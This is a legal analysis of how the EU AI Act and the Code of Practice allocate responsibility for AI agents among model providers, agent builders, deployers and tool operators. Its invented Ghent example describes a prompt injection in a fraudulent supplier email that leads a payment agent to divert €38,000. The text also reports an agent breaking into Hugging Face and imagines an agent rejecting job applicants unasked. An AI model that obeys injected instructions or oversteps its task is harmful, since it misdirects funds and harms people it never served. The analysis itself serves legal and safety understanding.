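# Who is responsible when an AI agent acts: duties of frontier AI providers and deployers under the EU AI Act and voluntary codes

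## The rules that apply to AI agents and when they take effect

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them through tools. A tool is anything outside the underlying model that the agent can call to act, such as a web browser, a program that runs code, an email account or a payment service. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and buy supplies. The European Union regulates them mainly through the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), commonly called the Omnibus, amended the Act two years later. Both texts divide the duties among several companies according to the part each plays, rather than making one company answerable for everything an agent does.

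In an invented example, a hotel group in Ghent subscribes to a purchasing agent that reads its supplier mailbox, checks each invoice against the order and pays it. A software firm in Lisbon built the agent and sells it under its own name. The firm rents access to the agent's language model from the large California developer that trained it. The agent sends payments through a bank's payment service. A fraudster sends an email that looks like a linen supplier's and contains a line aimed at the agent, saying that the supplier has changed banks and asking it to use a new account from now on. The agent pays €38,000 into that account.

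The Californian developer is the model provider, the Lisbon firm is the agent provider, the hotel group is the deployer (the organisation that uses the system under its own authority) and the bank is the tool operator. The developer could have trained the model to resist instructions inside a document, and the Lisbon firm could have held back payments to unfamiliar accounts. The hotel group could have had a clerk approve large sums, and the bank could have compared the name on the account with the name on the invoice. It is harder to determine whether the law required any of these measures, and the AI Act provides surprisingly little of the answer for this agent.

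### Agents under the Act's existing definitions

The Act has no separate legal category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the Act's definitions of general-purpose AI models and AI systems are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply to agents as well. The Commission uses the common understanding of an agent as something that can process input from its environment and, based on that processing, carry out actions that may affect the environment. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many systems. It usually also has some form of interface, which makes the whole an AI system.

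AI agents probably fall under the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. Article 3(1) broadly defines one as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, including decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Software that reads and pays invoices clearly fits this definition. It is less clear how well the Act's duties fit agents, because the Act sorts systems largely by the purpose their provider intended, and an agent with a browser and an email account can serve almost any purpose.

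The Commission also qualifies its description of AI agents with "typically", because the term has no legal definition and people use it for different things. It calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. A court could read the definitions differently, because an answer on a Commission website does not bind it.

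The term "Agentic AI" entered the Act in July 2026, when the Omnibus added an annex of codes for conformity assessment bodies, the outside organisations that check certain high-risk systems before sale. These bodies use the codes to state which kinds of AI they are competent to check. One code covers generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models. Another covers emerging technologies that fit nowhere else, "including Agentic AI". The Commission says most agents are systems based on general-purpose models, so one would expect them under the generative code. The mismatch suggests that the legislators had no settled view of what an agent is, but the annex creates no duties for people who build or use agents.

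### Where a duty of care can come from

The AI Act assigns specific duties to specific categories, rather than imposing a general duty of care on everyone who supplies or uses AI. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. Most AI systems fall outside the categories with demanding duties. The European Commission says in its general questions and answers on the Act that existing legislation governs the majority of AI systems, "without additional legal obligations".

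Article 4 applies to every provider and deployer of an AI system, whatever the system does. It concerns AI literacy, meaning the knowledge staff need to work with AI sensibly. The Omnibus softened this duty, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The hotel group should therefore teach its clerks something about the purchasing agent, but Article 4 does not require it to ensure that the agent makes payments carefully.

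The Act comes closest to the language of reasonable care in a ban that the Omnibus added to Article 5, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider may not market such a system, even if it never intended the output, when the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under Recital 12 of the amending text, adequacy is judged against the state of the art and by whether the safeguards demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking foreseeable circumvention into account. A judge in a negligence case would consider much the same questions. But the ban covers only one kind of harm, and the Act has no equivalent rule for an agent that sends money to the wrong person.

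The care a company owes therefore depends on three separate sources. One is statute. The AI Act and data protection law set specific duties for companies according to their role, and an authority can act on a breach before anyone is harmed.

National law also imposes fault-based liability. The rules differ between member states, but a person who has suffered damage must generally show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. This liability does not depend on the AI Act's categories, so the Lisbon firm, the hotel group or the bank can be liable even where the Act imposes no duties on them. For an ordinary purchasing agent, fault-based liability will often matter more than the Act.

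Companies can also take on duties voluntarily, as they do under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. When Meta launched its agent Muse in the United Kingdom in November 2026, it committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, said that Meta remains responsible, like any organisation that develops or deploys agents, for full compliance with UK data protection rules. Such commitments add to legal duties without replacing them, and their value depends on who can enforce them.

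### The layers of the Act

Several layers of rules can apply to one agent at the same time. Under Article 2 of the amended AI Act, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they bind providers who place systems or models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based, so a developer in California is covered. The Article exempts research, development and prototyping before release, as well as systems exclusively for military, defence or national security use. The pre-release exemption does not fit agents perfectly, because they can reach other people's systems while their makers are still testing them.

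The strictest rules are prohibitions. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the untargeted scraping of facial images. It counts the new bans on intimate imagery and child abuse material as one. For agents, the Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Providers may have to build safeguards into an agent's design to comply, so the manipulation ban may affect a firm that sells a persuasive sales agent even if the firm does not intend to manipulate anyone.

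The duties for general-purpose models fall on the model provider alone. Every provider must document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models with systemic risk carry additional duties. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider can ask the Commission to set this presumption aside, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. In deciding on a designation, the Commission may consider a model's autonomy and use of tools, which makes these rules directly relevant to agents. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

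Those duties address large-scale harm. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over models, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. A single diverted invoice is much less serious than these harms, but the weakness that allowed it might not be if thousands of firms use the same model.

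Transparency rules apply to an agent that deals with people or generates content. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless that is obvious, and synthetic text, images, audio and video must carry marks that software can detect. These rules apply when the purchasing agent writes to the linen supplier's accounts clerk about a missing order number. Whether the clerk would find it "obvious" that a machine wrote the message is open to argument. Desara Dushi, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel interviewed in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), traces the notion to the "average consumer" of EU consumer law and calls it vague.

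The most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems and cover risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or is itself such a product, as some medical software is. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas such as education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex III does not list paying a hotel's suppliers, but it would cover the Lisbon firm's agent if the firm sold it to sort applications for a reception job.

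This is the only layer of rules that covers the tool operator. Under Article 25(4), anyone who supplies tools or services for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs in order to comply. Suppliers who offer their tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The bank has no duties under this article because the purchasing agent is not high-risk.

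### The dates

The Omnibus moved the dates for the high-risk rules but kept the main dates for the model and transparency rules. Its final text, in force since 27 July 2026, gives the same dates as the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| From | What applies | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system |
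| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model duties; transparency rules | AI Office and national authorities; agent providers and deployers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on intimate imagery and child abuse material; machine-readable marking for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Providers and, for the bans, also deployers |
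| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III | Agent providers, deployers, tool suppliers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products and their safety components (Annex I) | The same parties |

Older guidance, including some of the Commission's own, still gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules. The legislators postponed those rules mainly because the technical standards detailing the requirements were not ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

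The duties applied to model providers for a year before the Commission could investigate or fine them. That year ended just after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A European association of small technology firms, quoted by Soares, found the timing "uncomfortable". Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

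A less visible exemption, which may matter more for agents, covers high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules apply to them. These systems stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain exempt for years. But providers can replace the model inside an agent and keep selling it under the same name. Recital 39 of the Omnibus, which explains the exemption, contains no test for whether a new model counts as a significant design change, so a provider that relies on the exemption risks losing it with every upgrade.

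### What signing the Code changes

The EU's main voluntary instrument in this field is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. Only model providers can use it to show that they meet the model duties, so it does not change the duties of the Lisbon firm, the hotel group or the bank. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose AI models, while its safety and security chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, puts that smaller group at 5 to 15 companies worldwide.

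Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice can demonstrate compliance by adhering to it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

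Signing the Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity, under which it would count as compliant until an authority showed otherwise. Under Recital 41 of the Omnibus, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not carry this presumption. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act; the Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties and publishes the result. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, but only such standards carry the presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. No model provider can therefore claim the presumption at present. A signatory can use the Code as an accepted way to prove compliance, but it still has to show that it did what the Code requires.

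A company can decline to sign the code without breaching the Act, but it has the same duties as a company that signs. It must show the Commission that it complies through what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". For a model with systemic risk, it must provide its own evidence that it has evaluated the model, dealt with the risks, reported incidents and secured its systems. This may well take more time and effort than signing.

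In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It had listed 28 in April. One company had since been added and eight removed, none of them a well-known developer of frontier models. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. TechInformed reported that xAI criticised the rest of the Code as "overreach". Meta has signed no part of the Code, objecting that it was too restrictive. No China-based company was among the signatories in 2025, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the September 2026 list.

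A much longer list of more than 180 organisations belongs to a different code on the transparency of AI-generated content. Being on that list does not show how a company manages the risks of its models.

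## Deciding who is the provider and who is the deployer

A company's role under the AI Act follows from what it has done with a particular model or system. One company can hold several roles for the same agent, and it can slip into a new role without noticing, for instance by giving the agent a different job. Five questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

1. Who developed the general-purpose model and placed it on the EU market?
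2. Who placed the agent on the market, or put it into service, under its own name?
3. Who uses the agent under its own authority?
4. Has anyone since rebranded the agent, substantially modified it or changed its purpose?
5. Has anyone retrained the model so heavily that they have become its provider?

### The definitions

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the terms behind the first three questions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service "under its own name or trademark", whether or not it charges for it. A company places a system or model on the market when it first makes it available in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use, or starts using it itself "in the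 Union for its intended purpose", so it can become a provider without selling anything.

In the Ghent example, the Californian developer placed the model on the market and the Lisbon firm placed the agent on the market. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and the agent in such an arrangement as two regulated objects. The model's provider has duties for the model, and the agent's provider and deployer have separate duties for the agent. The Lisbon firm must therefore meet its own duties even if the developer has met the model rules.

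A deployer is anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. The Commission explained what authority means in its guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, published in the Official Journal on 12 November 2026. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the deployer is whoever takes responsibility for deciding to deploy the system and for how it is used, even if someone else controls the technology. A business that hires an advertising agency and leaves any use of AI to the agency is not a deployer, but one that selects the tools or sets the parameters probably is.

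Those guidelines interpret only the transparency article, but the Act defines a deployer the same way throughout, so their reasoning should apply to the other articles too. The hotel group is the deployer because it decided to connect the purchasing agent to its mailbox and let the agent make payments, even though it cannot inspect how the agent works.

### Rebranding, modifying or repurposing an agent

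A company that starts as a deployer or distributor (a reseller, roughly) can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the current wording of Article 25(1), which lists three circumstances. The company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- (a) "put their name or trademark on a high-risk AI system" that is already on the market or in service;
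- (b) "make a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system" that is already on the market or in service, so that it remains high-risk;
- (c) "modify the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose AI system", so that a system not previously classified as high-risk becomes high-risk.

In all three cases, the resulting system is high-risk. The hotel group can connect its purchasing agent to ten more tools without becoming a provider under this article, as long as it doesn't use the agent for high-risk purposes.

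The Austrian regulator RTR calls a company that puts its own name on someone else's system a "quasi-manufacturer". Article 25(1)(a) applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently, which could mean that a reseller can leave the provider's duties with the original maker by contract. But RTR reads the clause as making the reseller the provider regardless of any such contract. A reseller that relies on its contract should expect an authority to take the stricter view, and may have to recover its costs from the maker afterwards.

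A substantial modification is a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. (The think tank CERRE published the paper in a series that had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.) The retailer's HR department starts using the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the original assessment did not anticipate this, Schnurr thinks it is likely to be a substantial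 modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for every job it advertises, retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer version. How each change is classified depends partly on whether the vendor described it in its initial assessment. Schnurr points out that this gives vendors a strategic choice, because an assessment that covers more changes leaves fewer for customers to reassess later.

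An agent's behaviour can also change without anyone editing it, as it accumulates memory and adjusts to feedback. Nannini and colleagues say that agents make it particularly hard to distinguish adaptation the provider anticipated from substantial modification. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. The original provider must deal with this problem, because Article 25(1)(b) applies only when a third party makes the modification.

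Repurposing is the easiest of the three to do by accident. Suppose the hotel group's personnel manager connects the purchasing agent to the recruitment mailbox and has it rank applicants for a reception job. The Lisbon firm sold the agent for paying invoices, and ranking job applicants is a high-risk use. The hotel group has changed the agent's purpose without anyone writing code, so it will have a provider's duties once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

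Under Article 25(2), the Lisbon firm would then cease to be the provider of that specific system, but it would have to cooperate with the hotel group. The Omnibus specified that this involves providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The duty does not apply if the firm has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Such a statement in the firm's documentation could leave the hotel group responsible for the conformity of software that it did not build and cannot inspect.

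### Retraining the model

The rules on models have their own test for modifications. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that, under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a developer that significantly modifies a general-purpose model may itself count as a provider. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as an indicator. A modifier becomes a model provider if its modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

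Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) of training data. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

- Original training: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.
- One third of that: 6 × 10^24 operations.
- A start-up's further training on 500 million tokens of invoices: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^8) = 6 × 10^20 operations.

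The start-up is below the threshold by a factor of 10,000. To cross it, the start-up would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens, which few companies could afford.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of a fixed amount. That amount is 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, which gives a threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24, and 10^23 for other general-purpose models, which gives about 3.3 × 10^22. The start-up remains far below both thresholds. A company that exceeds the relevant threshold takes on duties for its modification, such as adding its new training data to the existing documentation, but need not document the whole model again.

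Adding tools and prompts does not count towards the threshold. Writing instructions for the agent, connecting it to a payment service or giving it a memory does not change the model's parameters, so it uses no training compute. The computing power used to run the agent does not count either, because running it is not training. Reinforcement learning would count, because the developer adjusts the parameters according to how well the model performs its tasks.

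The compute test is predictable, which helps a start-up decide whether it needs a lawyer, but it is a poor measure of how much an agent builder has changed what a model does. Connecting a model to a bank can let it make payments it could previously only write about, yet the compute indicator stays at zero. A small amount of further training can also weaken a model's refusals. The Commission could still argue that such a change is significant, since compute is only an indicator, but a modifier well below the threshold could argue strongly against this.

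### Three ways to put an agent together

The number of companies involved depends on how the agent reaches its users.

| Set-up | Model provider | Agent provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory sells its own agent | The laboratory | The laboratory | The business customer |
| A start-up builds an agent on a laboratory's model | The laboratory | The start-up | The start-up's business customer |
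| A bank assembles an agent in-house | The laboratory that supplies the model | The bank | The bank |

A laboratory that sells its own agent has provider duties for both the model and the system, even if it offers the model only inside its own product. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains, citing Recital 97, that a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service. An exception applies to models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights, but it does not cover models with systemic risk.

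If staff in a laboratory's Dublin office use an unreleased agent for their daily work, and the agent runs on a model with systemic risk, the laboratory may already have placed that model on the market. The laboratory could argue that this use is still research or testing, which the Act exempts. Use in California alone would probably not count, because a company puts a system into service for its own use only if it uses the system in the Union.

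A start-up can become a provider in two ways. If it builds an agent around a model it licenses, it has developed a new AI system and is the provider under Article 3. Schnurr describes a company that instead licenses a finished general-purpose chat system. The company gives the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and the system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. He classifies the company as a provider under Article 25(1)(c) because it has given an existing system a high-risk purpose.

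A company has much the same duties on either route, but the help it can get differs. If it repurposes a finished system, it can ask that system's provider to cooperate under Article 25(2), unless the provider has opted out. If it builds on a bare model, it depends on the documentation that model providers owe their customers and, for a high-risk agent, on a written agreement with its suppliers.

The bank is both provider and deployer, even though it does not sell its agent, because it developed a system from a rented model and other companies' tools and put it into service for its own use. Hiring a contractor would not change this, since the definition of a provider includes a body that has a system developed by someone else. A court is unlikely to accept the argument that an internal program without a brand does not run "under its own name or trademark". That reading would exempt many in-house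 systems, although the Act expressly covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use.

How much the bank has to do depends on the agent's job. An agent that checks the bank's electricity bills brings few duties. One that evaluates consumers' creditworthiness is high-risk, and the bank must meet the provider's requirements as well as the deployer's. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent that assesses only companies, from their balance sheets and financial statements, is not high-risk. Neither is one that also assesses an owner who is backing the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit.

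### Agents with no fixed purpose

The high-risk category and Article 25(1)(c) both depend on an agent's intended purpose, and a general office agent may not have a definite one. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The definition does not include what customers actually do with the system.

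The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT determines its specific use and therefore defines its intended purpose. A user who chooses a high-risk use may then take on the provider's obligations under Article 25. This reading suits companies that sell general agents, but it is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of intended purpose, which refers to the provider's intention.

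The European Commission's draft puts more of the burden on the provider. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies especially when the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the forbidden use. Limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials.

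Under the draft's approach, banning a use in the terms gives a provider little protection if its marketing contradicts the ban. Suppose the Lisbon firm's terms forbid recruitment, but its demonstration video shows the agent sorting CVs. The firm has then been selling a high-risk system, and a hotel group that ranks applicants with it remains a deployer because it has not changed the system's purpose. If everything the firm publishes instead limits the agent to supplier payments, a hotel group that uses it for hiring becomes the provider, and the firm may have no duty to cooperate with it.

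The draft is less helpful where staff use a general assistant for part of a task. Schnurr imagines a company that gives one to all its employees. Some HR staff ask it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees, but the department still ranks candidates by hand. At a university, lecturers use it to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade students' answers against those solutions themselves. Schnurr finds it unclear whether such uses change the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one, and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers.

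Under the draft, keeping a person in the process does not affect whether a use falls within Annex III. It can help to show that the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which may exempt the system from the high-risk category. This exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people. Summarising a CV might qualify for the exemption, but systematically comparing candidates looks much more like profiling.

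The text is still a draft, dated 19 May 2026, and would not be binding even once adopted, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission extended the consultation to 23 July. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that sixteen arbitral institutions warned that day that the draft could impose duties on the wrong actors, because it left unclear whether the institution administering a case or the tribunal deciding it would be responsible. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* gave the end of 2026 as the expected date for the final text, but there was no sign of it by late November.

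The guidelines on Article 25 are further behind. The Commission promised guidance on value-chain responsibilities for 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). In a footnote to its May draft, the Commission said it was preparing separate Article 25 guidelines, but in late November its page on the article still linked to none. A company deciding whether a customer has changed a general agent's purpose therefore has only the Act's text and a non-binding draft to work from.

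### Tools and other companies' agents

The Act's term "operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A company that runs a tool for an agent is not on this list, but it may still have a role if the tool is itself an AI system. For example, a search service that uses a language model to answer questions is an AI system, so it has a provider. An ordinary payment service is not an AI system, so the company running it has duties under the Act only as a supplier to a high-risk system.

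When one company's agent calls another's, each agent has its own provider and deployer, but it can be unclear whether the first company also becomes a deployer of the second agent. If the hotel group's purchasing agent asks a freight company's agent to move a delivery, the group is probably not a deployer of the freight company's agent, for the same reason that a client who merely commissions an advertising agency is not a deployer of the agency's software. The answer is less clear if the purchasing agent finds a translation agent on an online marketplace, subscribes to it and starts sending it contracts. No person at the hotel group chose that agent, although the group authorised its own agent to choose.

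In its section on classifying complex systems, the Commission's May draft treats several AI systems as one if they together materially influence a decision about an individual. The same applies to agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions" if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a recruitment system into an agent that reads CVs, one that scores them and one that writes the rejections. Genuinely separable functions that are only preparatory or administrative can stay outside the high-risk rules.

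That rule works well against a single vendor that splits up its own product. The passage does not identify the provider of the combined system when its parts belong to different companies. A company that deliberately connected the parts would be the obvious candidate, but there may be no such company if the agents found one another while working.

Schnurr's example of a hospital shows how risk can build up between systems even when everyone has followed the rules. One vendor's system scores patients' surgical risk. A second vendor's system uses the score to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds for monitoring patients after surgery. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer patient data, staying within the changes it had planned for, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. Because the scores now mean something slightly different,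 the monitoring system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. None of the systems has undergone a substantial modification, which is the Act's usual trigger for a new assessment. The same problem can arise in a chain of agents whenever one company upgrades its model.

### Whether the roles fit agents

The Commission considers agents to be covered by the existing definitions. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, adds that greater autonomy may change which controls are reasonable but "does not move responsibility from the company to the agent". It advises companies to recheck an agent's classification whenever they change its purpose, data access, tools or affected users. Nannini and colleagues think legislators deliberately left out a category for agents so that the rules would not need rewriting for each new architecture. They recommend that providers start by listing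 the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, since these determine which laws apply.

A good practical argument for this position is that fixed roles keep attention on companies, which can pay fines and change their products. A new legal category would also need a settled definition of an agent, which does not yet exist.

The European lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the Act's definition of an AI system may not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). His objection looks weak, because the definition expressly allows for varying levels of autonomy. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has described the Act's coverage in uncomfortably vague terms, saying that it covers agents "mainly" as having elements of general-purpose AI systems (MLex, *AI agents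 covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*).

Schnurr raises a harder objection to answer, which is that Article 25(1)(c) assumes a person changes a system's purpose. An agent that can plan and has access to a company's systems may take up a high-risk task on its own. If the hotel group's manager tells the purchasing agent to clear the mailbox backlog, and the backlog includes forty job applications, the agent might rank them and reject thirty, which the Lisbon firm never intended and the manager never requested. Schnurr concludes that the article is "not well-suited" to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

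The Commission's draft would close part of this gap, because an agent sold as able to do anything would be high-risk from the start. But this could make a large share of general assistants high-risk, which is the outcome Schnurr warns against for deployers. It also wouldn't close the gap when a provider has limited its agent's purpose carefully and consistently, as it should under the draft. The hotel group would still be the agent's deployer, but there might be no provider of a high-risk system, and the applicants would then lose the protections that come with having one.

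Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, focus more on which duties go with each role. They argue that only model providers must address the risk of misuse, while agent providers face general cybersecurity requirements. The attacks that the Act lists for system providers, such as data poisoning, do not include prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads. They also note that the Code mentions risks from interactions between agents but leaves open whether model providers have any responsibility for them.

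This mismatch will probably affect more companies than the problem of autonomous repurposing. In the Ghent case, nobody disputes who the provider and the deployer are. The fraudster's email was a prompt injection, but even the general cybersecurity requirements don't apply to the Lisbon firm's agent, because it is not high-risk. The Californian developer must assess how people might misuse the technology if its model carries systemic risk, but it has never seen the hotel group's mailbox.

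## Assessing and limiting the risks of a model that can use tools

The Californian developer in the Ghent example usually knows before anyone else whether its model carries systemic risk, because it knows how much computing power it used for training. The procedure therefore starts when the developer notifies the Commission.

### Which models fall under the stricter rules

The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. First, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Second, the Commission can classify a model by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the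 model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the first condition, or of learning that it will. A developer planning a very large training run may therefore have to give notice before the run ends. The hypothetical model in the previous section, trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations, would exceed the compute threshold.

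The provider can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the provider can't substantiate this, the Commission rejects the argument and the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can also designate a model that it discovers without having been notified. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons. If the Commission maintains its decision, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

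A model's autonomy and tools count mainly on the second route, designation under the criteria in Annex XIII, since the compute presumption does not depend on them. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, these criteria include the training data, the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use, which fall under point (e) of the annex, "can be decisive".

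If a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, 40% below the presumption threshold, can work unattended for hours with a browser and a code runner, the Commission might find it equivalent to larger models and designate it. But the recital calls for an overall assessment and does not weight the criteria, so a long list of connected tools would probably not be enough alone. Tool access is also a slightly odd criterion for a model, because the companies that build agents choose many of the tools, and a developer's model could be designated partly because of what its customers did with it.

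Compute is a crude proxy for capability, and the Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a more direct measure. It applies principal components analysis to models' scores on a varied set of existing benchmarks (standard tests). This statistical method finds the few dimensions along which the scores vary together. A model's position on those dimensions indicates whether it is among the most advanced.

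The method can only detect what the benchmarks measure. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) set out to map 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks to the capabilities and propensities that matter under the Act, and argue that these benchmarks were not designed to measure systemic risks. A model could score modestly on exam questions and still be very good at operating a browser.

### From Article 55 to the Code's steps

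Three of the duties in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, which reproduces the legal text, concern risk assessment and protection:

- Under point (a), the provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
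- Under point (b), it must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it.
- Under point (d), it must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The European Commission's *Recital 114* confirms that these duties also apply when a laboratory offers the model only inside its own agent.

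Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies that sign it a sequence of steps for meeting the article's requirements.

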